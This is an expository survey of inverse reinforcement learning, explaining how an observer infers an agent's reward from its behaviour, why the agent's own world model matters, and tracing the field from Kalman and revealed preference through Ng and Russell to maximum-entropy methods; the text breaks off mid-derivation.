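# Inferring an agent's objectives from its behaviour, and the role of world models

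## What it means to infer an objective from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what an agent is trying to achieve from a record of what it does. The observed agent can be a person, an animal or a machine, and the observer is the person or algorithm doing the inferring. The observer expresses the objective as a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation and action, and searches for one that would explain the behaviour. Control engineers study nearly the same problem under the name inverse optimal control, usually with costs to minimise instead of rewards to maximise. Cognitive scientists use a Bayesian version, called inverse planning, to model how people infer one another's goals.

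Inferring an objective from behaviour is similar to what economists and psychologists call revealed preference, where a shopper's purchases show what she values. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, note that work on eliciting preferences mostly looks at single decisions, while inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) deals with sequences, in which each action changes what the agent can do next.

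Inferring an agent's objective is difficult because its behaviour depends on both what it wants and what it believes, and the observer can see neither. An agent that acts now for the sake of something later relies on an expectation about what its action will lead to, and that expectation may be wrong.

### A walker, a road and a bridge

Suppose a walker wants to reach a place that is worth 10 to her. The road always gets her there, but the effort of walking it subtracts 4 from that value. The bridge is shorter and subtracts only 1, but some days it is closed, and then she gains nothing from the trip. She believes the bridge is open with probability $p$. She may also dislike crossing it, by an amount $c$ on the same scale (zero if she doesn't mind it).

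The road is then worth $10 - 4 = 6$ to her. The bridge is worth $10p - 1 - c$, because she gets the 10 only if it is open but puts up with the effort and unpleasantness either way.

An observer sees her take the road. She may dislike the bridge, doubt that it is open, or both. Her choice looks the same in every case.

### The Markov decision process

The usual framework for problems like hers is the Markov decision process (MDP). In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe it as the framework shared by IRL and dynamic discrete choice, the branch of econometrics that estimates people's preferences from the decisions they make over time.

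A *state* is everything about the present situation that affects what can happen next. The walker can be in three states: at the fork, at the goal, or in front of a closed barrier. An *action* is something the agent can do in a state. At the fork, the walker can take the road or the bridge. The *transition function* $T(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The road leads to the goal with probability 1, while the bridge leads to either the goal or the barrier. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

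The *reward function* $r(s, a)$ assigns a number to each state and action, and represents the objective. Sometimes it is obvious, as in chess, where Rawat and Rust note that it is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. For most of what people do, such as scrambling an egg, nobody knows how to write it down. The *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards, so that a reward $t$ steps away counts for $\gamma^t$ of its full amount. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 that is ten steps away is worth about 3.5 now. The walk is short enough to leave discounting out.

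A *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. (Economists also use the word for taxes and regulations.) A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions that an agent goes through. Observers usually have trajectories and must estimate the policy from them. "Fork, road, goal" is a complete trajectory for the walker, but it doesn't indicate what she would do at the barrier, because she never got there.

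Two more quantities connect rewards to choices. The *value* $V(s)$ of a state is the total discounted reward that an agent can expect from that state onwards if it acts as well as possible. The *Q-value* $Q(s, a)$ is the same total for an agent that first takes action $a$ and acts as well as possible after that:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s').$$

The value of a state is the largest of its Q-values, which gives the *Bellman equation*:

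$$V(s) = \max_a \Big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \Big].$$

In words, the value of a situation is the best action's immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the situation that follows. For the walker, the goal has value 10 and the barrier has value 0. At the fork, the Q-value of the road is $-4 + 10 = 6$. The bridge gives an immediate reward of $-1 - c$ and an expected value of $10p + 0 \cdot (1-p)$ afterwards, so its Q-value is $10p - 1 - c$, as before.

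The probability in that last sum is the walker's own $p$, so how often the bridge is really open affects her decision only through her beliefs about it.

### The world, the agent's model and the observer's assumption

It is easy to write a single $T$ for the transition function and forget whose it is. There are at least three candidates.

The *true dynamics* are the actual probabilities with which actions lead from one state to the next. Suppose the bridge is open nearly every day. The *agent's world model* is what the observed agent believes, or acts as if it believes, about those probabilities. The walker found the barrier down on her first visit and has doubted ever since that the bridge will be open. The *observer's assumed model* is the set of probabilities that the observer attributes to the agent when inferring the reward. This observer sees from the bridge-keeper's log that the bridge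 is nearly always open and assumes the walker knows this, so the observer will attribute her choice of the road to dislike rather than doubt.

People's models of the world go wrong in systematic ways. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, mention the tennis ball that goes into the net and the car that skids on an icy road, and they cite a classic experiment in which people's judgments about projectiles were closer to Aristotelian physics than to Newton's. People tend to underestimate inertia. A driver who does so will look clumsy, though each action may be close to the best one in the world as the driver imagines it. Animals' models go wrong too. *Inverse Rational Control* (2018), which infers an agent's internal model from the way it forages, gives the example of an experiment in which the reward rate at each location is fixed, but an animal may naturally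 assume that the rates change.

The phrase "acts as if" matters because an agent need not store a world model anywhere an observer could point to. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines a world model as any approximation of the transition function with bounded error, which may be only implicit in the agent's policy. For inferring objectives, the model can also be badly wrong, as long as the agent's choices follow from it.

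In most IRL methods, the observer assumes that the agent's model of the world matches the true dynamics. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) gives the standard formulation, an MDP with a known transition function and an unknown reward. Economists use the term "rational expectations" for the assumption that people's beliefs match the actual probabilities, and Rawat and Rust call it a strong assumption. It is practical because an observer with enough data can estimate how often the bridge is open, but has no record of what walkers believe.

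The assumption is probably safer for experienced agents, who have had time to learn how things work, than for novices, but it can still fail. Anderson, Rosen, Rust and Wong (2025) studied professional tennis players, who have served many thousands of times, and argued that their less-than-optimal play comes from distorted beliefs about how the direction of a serve affects the chance of winning. Rawat and Rust explain that the study could infer those beliefs because the reward was hardly in doubt, since the server wants to win the game. For most other behaviour, observers are less certain of the reward.

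### Running the calculation backwards

Richens and colleagues set out how goal, world model and policy fit together. Planning starts from a goal and a world model and works out a policy. IRL starts from a policy and a world model and works out the goal. (One can also start from the policy and the goal and recover the world model, roughly as the tennis study did.)

In a finite MDP with a discount factor below 1, exactly one value function satisfies the Bellman equation, so the reward and the dynamics together determine which actions are best, apart from ties. But many reward functions lead to the same policy, so an observer cannot identify the reward from the policy alone. In the extreme case, the reward is zero everywhere, which makes all actions equally good and any behaviour optimal. The problem as stated does not rule out this useless answer, so the observer needs further assumptions to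 find a better one.

Some of those assumptions concern how the agent turns its preferences into actions, which Skalse and Abate call the behavioural model. In the simplest model, the agent always takes the action with the highest Q-value. In the other common models, it can make mistakes, but better actions are more likely than worse ones. In all of these models, the agent is optimal apart from some noise, and Skalse and Abate expect that to be wrong in most real situations. Allowing for mistakes also adds a possible explanation of the walker's choice, since she may have meant to take the bridge and turned the wrong way.

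### Copying the behaviour or recovering the objective

An observer who only wants a machine to do what the expert did can skip most of this. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) describes the goal of imitation learning as a policy that closely replicates the expert's behaviour, with the reward often unavailable or unused. The most direct method is behaviour cloning, which uses pairs of states and expert actions to fit a function that predicts the action from the state. This requires no theory of why the expert acted that way and no assumption that the expert acted well. A robot that copies the walker will take the road, and as long as it makes her trip in her circumstances, it doesn't matter whether she avoided the bridge out of dislike or doubt.

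A cloned policy can fail when circumstances change. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, give the example of a robot that has to drive across a city as fast as possible and has some expert routes to learn from. A cloned policy may learn to turn right at a particular intersection, but it has no example to follow at an intersection the expert never visited. Even on familiar routes, small errors accumulate, because each one takes the robot a little further from the states in the data and its next error is then likely to be larger. One remedy is to let the robot drive, ask the expert for the right action in each state it reached, and train again on the enlarged data. This works well on many tasks, but it needs an expert who is still available.

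IRL would instead look for what the expert's routes have in common, such as higher speed limits or fewer stop signs, and let the robot plan its own route using those preferences. Inferring the objective also helps when the robot's body differs from the expert's, because the objective can still make sense for the robot even though the expert's movements may be impossible or wasteful for it.

This advantage depends on recovering the right objective. Rawat and Rust warn that an observer who fails to separate preferences from dynamics in city driving data can end up with a vehicle that drives well in the city but badly in the countryside, which is the same problem the cloned policy has.

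### What the observer wants the answer for

How much the ambiguity matters depends on how the observer intends to use the inferred objective. It hardly matters for imitating the agent under unchanged conditions.

Predicting behaviour under new conditions is harder. Suppose the town puts up a sign at the fork that reliably shows when the bridge is open. A walker who took the road only because she doubted the bridge was open will start using the bridge, while one who strongly dislikes the bridge will stay on the road. An observer who has recorded only that a walker takes the road cannot tell which to expect.

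Economists face this problem on a larger scale. Denmark has long had one of the highest taxes on new cars in the world, and the rate has varied so little that past data give almost no direct evidence of what a cut would do. Gillingham and colleagues (2022), whose work Rawat and Rust describe, estimated what Danish car owners want and computed how they would behave under other tax rates. In their model, combining a lower tax on new cars with a higher tax on fuel made most citizens better off, raised more revenue and reduced carbon dioxide emissions. These results are simulated, and their accuracy depends on the accuracy of the inferred preferences. Todd and Wolpin (2006) provide some evidence that forecasts of this kind can succeed. They fitted a model to the control group of a field experiment and accurately predicted how the treated group would change its behaviour.

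Someone who wants to help the agent needs a different part of the answer. Telling the walker that the bridge is open helps if she doubts that it is, but not if she dislikes the bridge, in which case repairing the road would help her more. However, a helper does not always need to know the whole reward function. Reddy and colleagues consider a person who operates a robot arm by remote control and misjudges how it responds. To assist, the machine needs to infer where the operator is trying to move the arm next and choose a command that will actually move it there, which it can do without knowing what the operator wants the arm for.

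Responsibility depends on intent, meaning the outcomes an agent acts to bring about, as opposed to those it merely causes or foresees. Suppose this time that the walker takes the bridge when it is closed for repairs, with no barrier up, and ruins the fresh concrete. Her footprints are the same whether or not she knew it was closed. If she thought it was open, she damaged it by accident on the way to her goal. If she knew it was closed, she also knew it would not get her there, so an observer who still thinks she wanted to reach the goal has to find some other reason for her choice.

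## From Kalman's inverse problem to inverse reinforcement learning

Control engineers worked on a version of this problem more than thirty years before it was called inverse reinforcement learning. Normally an engineer writes down a cost function and computes the controller that minimises it. In his 1964 paper "When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?", Rudolf Kalman started from the controller and asked which cost functions, if any, it minimises. Economists know Kalman mostly for his filter, a method for estimating hidden quantities that change over time. Bernhard and Deschamps (2017), in *Kalman on dynamics and control*, also credit him with a key part in recursive macroeconomics.

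### Linear control with quadratic costs

Suppose an operator has to keep a chemical reactor at a set temperature. Let $x$ be the number of degrees by which the reactor is too hot, and $u$ the heating she applies (negative when she cools it). The temperature error changes at the rate

$$x' = ax + bu.$$

The number $a$ determines how the error changes if she does nothing. If $a$ is zero, the error stays as it is. If $a$ is positive, the error grows, because a hotter reaction runs faster and gives off more heat. The number $b$ is the strength of the equipment. This system is linear, since doubling both the error and the heating doubles the rate of change.

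The operator follows the rule $u = -kx$, so she applies $k$ units of cooling for every degree of excess heat. An observer who knows $k$ wants to know what she is trying to achieve, and assumes that she is minimising a quadratic cost, added up over all future time:

$$\int_0^\infty (q x^2 + u^2)\, dt.$$

Squaring means that errors in either direction count, and that large errors count more than proportionally. The weight $q$ is how much she minds temperature errors compared with effort. The weight on effort can be fixed at 1, because multiplying both weights by the same positive number doesn't change which rule is best.

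To solve the forward problem, suppose that the lowest achievable cost starting from an error $x$ is $px^2$ for some number $p$. The continuous-time version of the Bellman equation is then

$$0 = \min_u \big[\, q x^2 + u^2 + 2px(ax + bu) \,\big].$$

The best $u$ is $-bpx$, so $k = bp$. Putting this back into the equation and dividing by $x^2$ gives the scalar *Riccati equation*, $q + 2ap - b^2p^2 = 0$. An engineer would solve it for $p$ and get $k$. The observer already has $k$, so she can substitute $p = k/b$ and solve for $q$ instead:

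$$q = k^2 - \frac{2ak}{b}.$$

### The same rule under different dynamics

The formula for $q$ contains $a$ and $b$, so the observer cannot use it without a model of the reactor. Take $b = 1$ and an operator who applies three units of cooling per degree, so $k = 3$.

| Assumed $a$ | Inferred $q$ | Conclusion about the operator |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | She minds temperature errors a great deal |
| 1 | 3 | She minds them a third as much |
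| 2 | −3 | No admissible cost explains what she does |

The inferred $q$ falls as $a$ rises because an unstable reactor needs a lot of cooling even if the operator hardly minds the error. When $a = 1$, bringing the temperature back with the least control effort already takes two units of cooling per degree, and only cooling beyond that reflects how much the operator cares about accuracy.

When $a = 2$, the method that takes the least effort applies four units per degree, and she applies only three. This is a mistake whatever her priorities are. If the reactor starts one degree too hot, her rule gives a total squared effort of 4.5 and a total squared error of 0.5. Applying four units per degree would reduce these to 4 and 0.25, because the temperature returns to normal sooner. A negative $q$ solves the equation, but it would mean that she likes temperature errors, and then she would do better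 to stop cooling and let the reactor run away.

If the operator believes that $a = 1$, her rule is exactly optimal for $q = 3$. An observer who has measured the reactor and found that $a = 2$ might wrongly conclude that she has no consistent objective, because the observer is using the true dynamics instead of the dynamics she believes in.

Kalman's analysis allowed any number of state variables but only one control. He proved that a stabilising linear rule is optimal for some quadratic cost exactly when a quantity called the return difference has a magnitude of at least 1 at every frequency. Roughly, this means the feedback never makes the system more sensitive to disturbances, slow or fast. For the reactor, the condition reduces to $k \geq 2a/b$, which the third row of the table fails.

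In the scalar case, the observer who knows $a$ and $b$ gets a single value of $q$, but with more state variables she usually can't determine the cost uniquely. For two state variables and one control, a linear rule has two coefficients, while a quadratic cost on the state has three weights (one for each square and one for the product), so the rule cannot determine all three.

### Revealed preference in economics

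Economists had asked a similar question about consumers. In 1938, Paul Samuelson proposed studying consumers through what they buy, without first assuming a utility that nobody can measure. He required their choices to be consistent, meaning that a consumer who picks one basket when she could have afforded another should not later pick the second when she could have afforded the first.

For example, suppose apples cost 1 and loaves cost 2, and she buys two apples and four loaves for 10, when four apples and two loaves would have cost 8. The next week the prices swap, and she buys four apples and two loaves for 10, although the first week's basket would now cost 8. If she prefers more of each good to less, no fixed set of preferences explains both purchases. Her purchases, like the actions of the operator who undercools an unstable reactor, are not optimal for any admissible objective.

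Sydney Afriat extended this in 1967 to any finite list of prices and purchases. The test is whether the choices form a cycle, in which the shopper chooses basket A over B, B over C, and C over A. Afriat showed that if there is no such cycle, one can use numbers that satisfy a set of linear inequalities to construct a utility function that explains all the purchases. He required that the shopper always wants more of something, because otherwise a utility function that gives every basket the same value would explain any purchases.

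The shopper's objectives are easier to infer than the operator's, because the prices and her spending show which other baskets she could have bought. An observer has no comparable evidence of what the operator expects her reactor to do. Econometricians, including John Rust in 1987, later applied the same reasoning to decisions over time. Rawat and Rust write that their field and inverse reinforcement learning began independently and arrived at similar mathematics.

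### What human movement minimises

People could reach for a cup or walk to a door in countless ways, yet they tend to move similarly, so researchers who study movement ask what people optimise. In 1984, Neville Hogan proposed that some voluntary movements minimise jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, and compared the resulting predictions with measured movements. This is still the forward approach, in which the researcher guesses an objective and tests it.

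In 2010, Katja Mombaur and colleagues used the inverse approach to study how people walk to a given position and end up facing a given direction. They recorded people's paths and assumed that people minimise a weighted sum of several terms, such as the time taken and the accelerations in different directions. To find the weights, they used an inner loop that computes the best path for a given set of weights, and an outer loop that compares this path with the recorded ones and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. They then used the fitted weights to plan natural-looking paths for the humanoid robot HRP-2.

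This method is more flexible than Kalman's formula, since the inner loop can handle costs and dynamics that have no closed-form solution. It can also use imperfect data, because it looks for the closest match to the recorded paths without requiring them to be exactly optimal. But it can only find weights for terms that the researchers included. If people choose their paths partly to avoid looking awkward, and no term represents this, the method will attribute the effect to other terms. The inner loop also needs a model of how the body moves, so a wrong model can distort the weights, just as a wrong $a$ distorted $q$.

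Some roboticists still prefer "inverse optimal control" to "inverse reinforcement learning". The lecture notes *An Invitation to Imitation* use "inverse optimal control" throughout, as the older and more widely used term.

### Russell's statement of the problem

Stuart Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning to machine learning in 1998. He defined the task as determining the reward function that an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour over time in a variety of circumstances, measurements of its sensory inputs, and a model of the physical environment, including the agent's body.

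The second input covers what the agent can perceive, which isn't enough to show what it believes. For example, two operators can read the same thermometer and disagree about how quickly the reactor will heat up. The third input is a model of the environment itself, so an observer who follows this statement literally will assume the agent has an accurate world model.

Russell had animals in mind as well as machines. A foraging bee has to weigh nectar against flight time and the risk from wind and predators, and a biologist who assumes a particular trade-off is assuming part of what she wants to find out. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) give birdsong as another example. Russell's other motivation was engineering, where designers often cannot write down the reward for a task such as driving well. Arora and Doshi (2018) define the problem partly as a way to avoid specifying a reward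 function by hand.

In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) gave the first algorithms for the problem and argued that a reward function describes a task more briefly than a policy does and carries over better to new situations. The McGill slides call this a presupposition, which seems right, since whether it holds depends on the task. A reward function for chess is far shorter than a policy for playing it, but a policy like "always turn left" is about as short as any reward function that could explain it.

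### The inequality for optimal rewards

Ng and Russell first considered the easiest case, in which the number of states is finite and the observer knows the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the agent's entire policy, including its actions in states it rarely visits. They assumed that the reward depends only on the state, so $R$ is a list with one number per state.

Parr (2024), in *Learning From Observing Behavior*, renumbers the actions, which simplifies the notation. In each state, call whatever the agent does there $a_1$, so that its policy becomes "always take $a_1$". For each action $a$, let $P_a$ be the matrix whose rows give the probabilities of the next state from each current state. If the agent follows its policy, the value of each state is its reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state:

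$$V = R + \gamma P_{a_1} V, \qquad \text{so} \qquad V = (I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R.$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix. The inverse exists because $\gamma$ is less than 1, and it equals $I + \gamma P_{a_1} + \gamma^2 P_{a_1}^2 + \dots$, which gives the agent's expected discounted number of visits to each state.

The policy is optimal if the agent can never do better by taking a different action. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, writes out the comparison. Every action in a state earns the same immediate reward $R(s)$, so this term cancels, and the actions differ only in where they lead. The policy is therefore optimal exactly when $P_{a_1} V \succeq P_a V$ for every other action $a$, where $\succeq$ means that the inequality holds in every state. Substituting the expression for $V$ gives Ng and Russell's condition:

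$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \succeq 0 \qquad \text{for every } a \neq a_1.$$

A reward function makes the observed policy optimal if and only if it satisfies this condition. With $N$ states and $m$ actions, the condition consists of $N(m-1)$ inequalities, all linear in the unknown rewards.

The transition matrices appear twice. The difference $P_{a_1} - P_a$ compares where the chosen action leads with where an alternative would have led, and the inverse accounts for what follows if the agent continues with its policy. Both should use the probabilities the agent believes, but Ng and Russell, like most later researchers, used a single known set.

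A small example shows how much depends on this. A rat lives in a box with two chambers and two levers. The first lever always takes it to the right-hand chamber and the second to the left-hand one, wherever it starts. The rat always presses the first lever. In both states, the condition simplifies to

$$R(\text{right}) - R(\text{left}) \geq 0,$$

so the rat likes the right-hand chamber at least as much as the left. Now suppose the experimenter swapped the levers overnight. The rat has not noticed and presses the first lever as usual. An observer who uses the new wiring gets the opposite inequality and concludes that it likes the left-hand chamber at least as much. If both levers led to the same place, the two matrices would be equal and the condition would become $0 \geq 0$, which every reward function satisfies. The rat's presses would then say nothing about which chamber it likes.

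### Why zero reward always qualifies

Setting $R = 0$ satisfies Ng and Russell's condition for any policy and transition probabilities, because it makes the left side zero. More data cannot rule out this solution, since the condition already assumes complete knowledge of the policy. Giving every state the same reward also satisfies the condition, because every state then has the same value and it makes no difference where an action leads.

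Other solutions are less trivial. Multiplying a solution by a positive number gives another solution, and so does adding two solutions. For the rat, rewards of 1 for the right-hand chamber and 0 for the left-hand one satisfy the condition, as do 100 and 99, or 0 and −5. Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell had shown in 1999, in work on reward shaping, that a designer can change a reward function in certain systematic ways without changing the best policy.

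Kalman and Afriat ruled out the trivial solution by assumption. Kalman's problem includes a cost for effort, so the total cost cannot be zero everywhere, and Afriat's shopper always wants more. Ng and Russell made no such assumption about what the agent wants, so they needed another way to choose among the solutions.

Researchers are still looking for better ways to rule out trivial solutions such as a zero reward. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* (2024) adds a bad policy for comparison, such as one that picks actions at random, and looks for the reward function that maximises the gap in reward between the expert's behaviour and the bad policy. A zero reward makes this gap zero, so the search avoids it whenever another reward function gives a positive gap. In the paper's experiments, a few bad trajectories were enough.

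### Choosing a reward by linear programming

Ng and Russell suggested preferring rewards for which the agent's choices are clearly better than the alternatives. In each state, they took the difference between the value of the chosen action and that of the next best one, and looked for the reward function with the largest total difference. Since multiplying all the rewards by a large number would increase this total without limit, they also capped the size of each reward at some $R_{\max}$. Finally, they subtracted a penalty for large rewards, which encourages solutions that reward only a few states. Altogether, the observer maximises

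$$\sum_{s} \min_{a \neq a_1} \Big[ (P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \Big](s) \; - \; \lambda \sum_s |R(s)|$$

subject to the earlier inequalities and the cap. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. This is a linear programme (after a standard rewriting of the minimum and the absolute values), meaning that it maximises a linear quantity under linear constraints, and computers can solve such problems efficiently even when they are large. Parr's version is slightly simpler and adds up the differences from all the other actions, not just the next best.

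For the rat, the programme maximises $2\,[R(\text{right}) - R(\text{left})]$ minus the penalty. With a cap of 1 and any $\lambda$ below 2, the solution assigns a reward of 1 to the right-hand chamber and −1 to the left. If $\lambda$ is above 2, the penalty outweighs any gain and both rewards drop to zero, so the observer has to choose $\lambda$ carefully.

The answer of 1 and −1 also implies that the rat dislikes the left-hand chamber as strongly as it likes the right. The observer has no evidence of this dislike, because the rat would behave in the same way if it found the left-hand chamber pleasant and the right-hand one slightly more so. The dislike comes from the criterion that favours large differences. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* notes that Ng and Russell presented their criteria as heuristics and expected that others might work as well.

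### Larger problems and recorded trajectories

A list with one reward per state is impossible when there are infinitely many states, as there are for a car whose position and speed vary continuously. For these problems, Ng and Russell wrote the reward as a weighted sum of features that the observer chooses in advance:

$$R(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \alpha_i\, \phi_i(s).$$

Here $\phi_i(s)$ is the value of feature $i$ in state $s$, and $\alpha_i$ is its weight. In driving, one feature might indicate whether the car has collided and another whether it is in the right-hand lane. The observer then needs to find only the $d$ weights. She cannot check the inequality in infinitely many states, so she checks a finite sample. There may also be no weights that make the observed policy optimal, so the programme allows violations of the inequality but counts each one at double its size.

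Their last algorithm is for an observer who has only recorded trajectories. It begins with a random policy to compare with the agent's and then repeats a cycle:

1. Estimate how much of each feature the agent's trajectories accumulate, with later amounts discounted, and do the same for every comparison policy so far.
2. Use linear programming to find weights that make the agent's behaviour look as much better than the comparison policies as possible.
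3. Compute the best policy for the resulting reward, add it to the comparison policies and start again.

Each new policy tests the current reward. If the policy behaves differently from the agent and still scores at least as well, the reward doesn't explain the agent's behaviour, and the next round has to find weights that score the agent higher than the policy.

The observer no longer needs to write down transition matrices, but she still needs a simulator or some other way to find out what would happen under policies the agent never followed. The simulator's dynamics affect the inferred reward just as the matrices did. Solving a new planning problem in every round also takes a lot of computation. Parr tells his students that the algorithm was not very practical or efficient, but that it was an important first step.

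### The experiments

Ng and Russell tested their algorithms on small simulated problems, summarised in slides on *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The first is a five-by-five grid, where the agent starts in the bottom-left corner and receives a reward of 1 in the top-right. It can try to move in four directions, but 30% of the time it moves at random. With 25 states and four actions, there are 75 inequalities for 25 unknown rewards. The Gradient reproduces the inferred rewards, which become simpler as the penalty $\lambda$ increases.

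The second problem, the mountain car, has a continuous state: the car's position and velocity. In one version, the car has to get out of a valley and receives a reward of -1 for each step. In the other, the reward is at the bottom of the valley. The observer builds its estimate of the reward from 26 evenly spaced bell-shaped functions.

The third experiment used recorded trajectories. The agent moved around a unit square in steps of 0.2, with random noise of up to 0.1 in each direction, and received a reward of 1 in a 0.2 by 0.2 region in one corner. The observer had 225 bell-shaped features and, for each policy, 5,000 trajectories of 30 steps. The best policy for the inferred reward differed from the best policy for the true reward 3% to 10% of the time. When Ng and Russell scored both policies using the true reward, they found no significant difference in quality.

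That is a good result for an observer who wants a machine to perform the same task. It is weaker evidence that the algorithm found the right objective, because Ng and Russell scored the policies in the environment where the agent had acted, and policies with quite different objectives can earn nearly the same reward in one environment. The experiments also favoured the algorithm because the demonstrations came from optimal policies in simulated worlds with known dynamics, so the agent had no mistakes or misconceptions that could mislead the observer. Ng and Russell named suboptimal behaviour as an important problem for later work.

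## Choosing one reward function from demonstrations

Ng and Russell left two problems unsolved. Many reward functions explain the same behaviour equally well, and real demonstrations are rarely optimal for any of them. Between 2004 and 2010, machine-learning researchers found several ways around these problems. One was to make sure only that a machine performs as well as the expert, without trying to find the true reward. Another was to assume that the agent's choices are partly random, so that an observer can judge a reward function by how probable it makes the recorded behaviour. Econometricians had used the same formula for random choice since the 1970s, but they explained the randomness differently.

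### Matching what the expert accumulates

*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses highway driving as an example. A driver balances speed, distance to other cars, choice of lane and many other things. Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but they doubted that they could write down the right weight for each of these. They assumed, as Ng and Russell had for large problems, that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$, with each feature between 0 and 1.

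The *feature expectations* of a policy are the amounts of each feature that it accumulates on average, with later amounts discounted:

$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \phi(s_t) \,\Big|\, \pi\Big].$$

Because the reward is linear in the features, the expected total reward of a policy is $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$. Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore earn the same reward, whatever the weights are. If the machine's feature expectations are within a distance $\epsilon$ of the expert's, $\mu_E$, then

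$$|w \cdot \mu(\pi) - w \cdot \mu_E| \;\leq\; \|w\|\,\|\mu(\pi) - \mu_E\| \;\leq\; \epsilon$$

for all weights $w$ of length at most 1. The observer doesn't know the expert's weights, but the bound covers them along with all the others. This is why matching the features guarantees good performance without recovering the reward.

To find a matching policy, Abbeel and Ng used nearly the same cycle as Ng and Russell's last algorithm. Each round finds the weights, of length at most 1, for which the expert outscores every policy found so far by the largest margin, then adds the best policy for those weights to the list. The cycle stops when this margin is at most $\epsilon$. The designer can then pick an acceptable policy from the list, or have the machine choose one at random at the start of each trip. In the second case, the probabilities are set so that the average feature expectations are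 within $\epsilon$ of the expert's.

A mixture like this can match the expert's features but behave quite differently. Suppose the only features are the lanes, and an expert spends 60% of each trip in the right lane and 40% in the left. A machine that spends 60% of its trips entirely in the right lane and the rest entirely in the left has the same feature expectations but never changes lanes. If the expert cares only about lanes, the two drivers do equally well. If she also enjoys overtaking, which the features leave out, the guarantee weakens. Abbeel and Ng showed that the loss is then at most proportional to the largest error in describing her reward with those features.

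They also proved that the number of rounds and the number of demonstrations required depend on the number of features, not the number of states. The bounds are conservative. With 15 features, a discount factor of 0.9 and an allowed loss of a tenth of the largest possible reward, the formula gives about 19,000 demonstrations for a 95% chance of success. In a driving simulator with 15 features, a single two-minute demonstration was enough to reproduce a driving style, as judged by eye. In another experiment, on a grid of 128 by 128 squares, the method approached the expert's performance with far fewer demonstrations than three methods that copied the expert's actions directly. The true reward in that experiment was an exact weighted sum of the features, which is the best case for the method.

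Abbeel and Ng tested their algorithm on five driving styles that one of them demonstrated in the simulator, some of them deliberately bad. In two of the bad styles, the car was in collision about 6% of the time. In one, the driver left the road on the right and came back to hit cars in the right lane. In the other, the driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored everyone else. For the driver who was aiming at cars, the algorithm gave collisions a weight of 0.108, larger than the weight of any lane. For the other driver, it gave collisions 0.009 and the middle lane 0.813. The weights distinguished deliberate collisions from incidental ones, because staying in the middle lane already accounted for the second driver's crashes. This is encouraging, but it rests on one short demonstration of each style, and Abbeel and Ng stress that their theory guarantees nothing about the weights.

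Like Ng and Russell's algorithm, the method needs the transition probabilities or a simulator. The expert's feature expectations come from what happened on the road, which may differ from what she predicted. If she underestimates how slippery the ice is and skids, a machine that matches her feature expectations will skid as often as she does.

Maximum-margin planning, which Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich proposed in 2006, looks for one reward function that scores the demonstration higher than every alternative. The required margin is larger for alternatives that differ more from the demonstration. Rawat and Rust explain that this works poorly when the demonstration doesn't score clearly higher than the alternatives, either because the expert makes mistakes or because the features leave out something the expert cares about.

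### The least committed explanation

Matching the features leaves the observer with too many policies to choose from. Suppose a taxi driver has three routes to the airport, with zero, one and two awkward turns, and averages half a turn per trip. She might take the first two routes equally often, or take the first on three-quarters of her trips and the third on the rest. Both patterns fit the average, but each implies that she never takes one of the routes, and the average gives no evidence for that.

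Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made the choice using a principle from the physicist Edwin Jaynes. The principle selects the probability distribution with the highest entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, from all those that fit the known averages. The resulting model favours one path over another only as much as the feature counts require.

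Let $\zeta$ be a path, $f_\zeta$ its feature counts and $\tilde f$ the average feature counts of the demonstrations. The observer maximises the entropy $-\sum_\zeta P(\zeta)\log P(\zeta)$, subject to $\sum_\zeta P(\zeta) f_\zeta = \tilde f$ and to the probabilities adding up to 1. With a Lagrange multiplier $\theta_i$ for each feature and another, $\lambda$, for the total, setting the derivative with respect to each $P(\zeta)$ to zero gives

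$$-\log P(\zeta) - 1 + \theta \cdot f_\zeta + \lambda = 0,$$

and therefore

$$P(\zeta) = \frac{e^{\theta \cdot f_\zeta}}{Z(\theta)}, \qquad Z(\theta) = \sum_{\zeta} e^{\theta \cdot f_\zeta}.$$

The multipliers are reward weights, and $\theta \cdot f_\zeta$ is the total reward of the path. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely. Choosing with probabilities proportional to the exponential of value is called *softmax choice*.

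For the taxi driver, the weight that produces an average of half a turn is about −0.83. With this weight, she takes the three routes on 61.6%, 26.8% and 11.6% of her trips.

The same weights also make the demonstrations as probable as possible. The average log-probability of the demonstrated paths is $L(\theta) = \theta \cdot \tilde f - \log Z(\theta)$, and differentiating $\log Z(\theta)$ gives the feature counts that the model expects, so

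$$\nabla L(\theta) = \tilde f - \sum_\zeta P(\zeta)\, f_\zeta.$$

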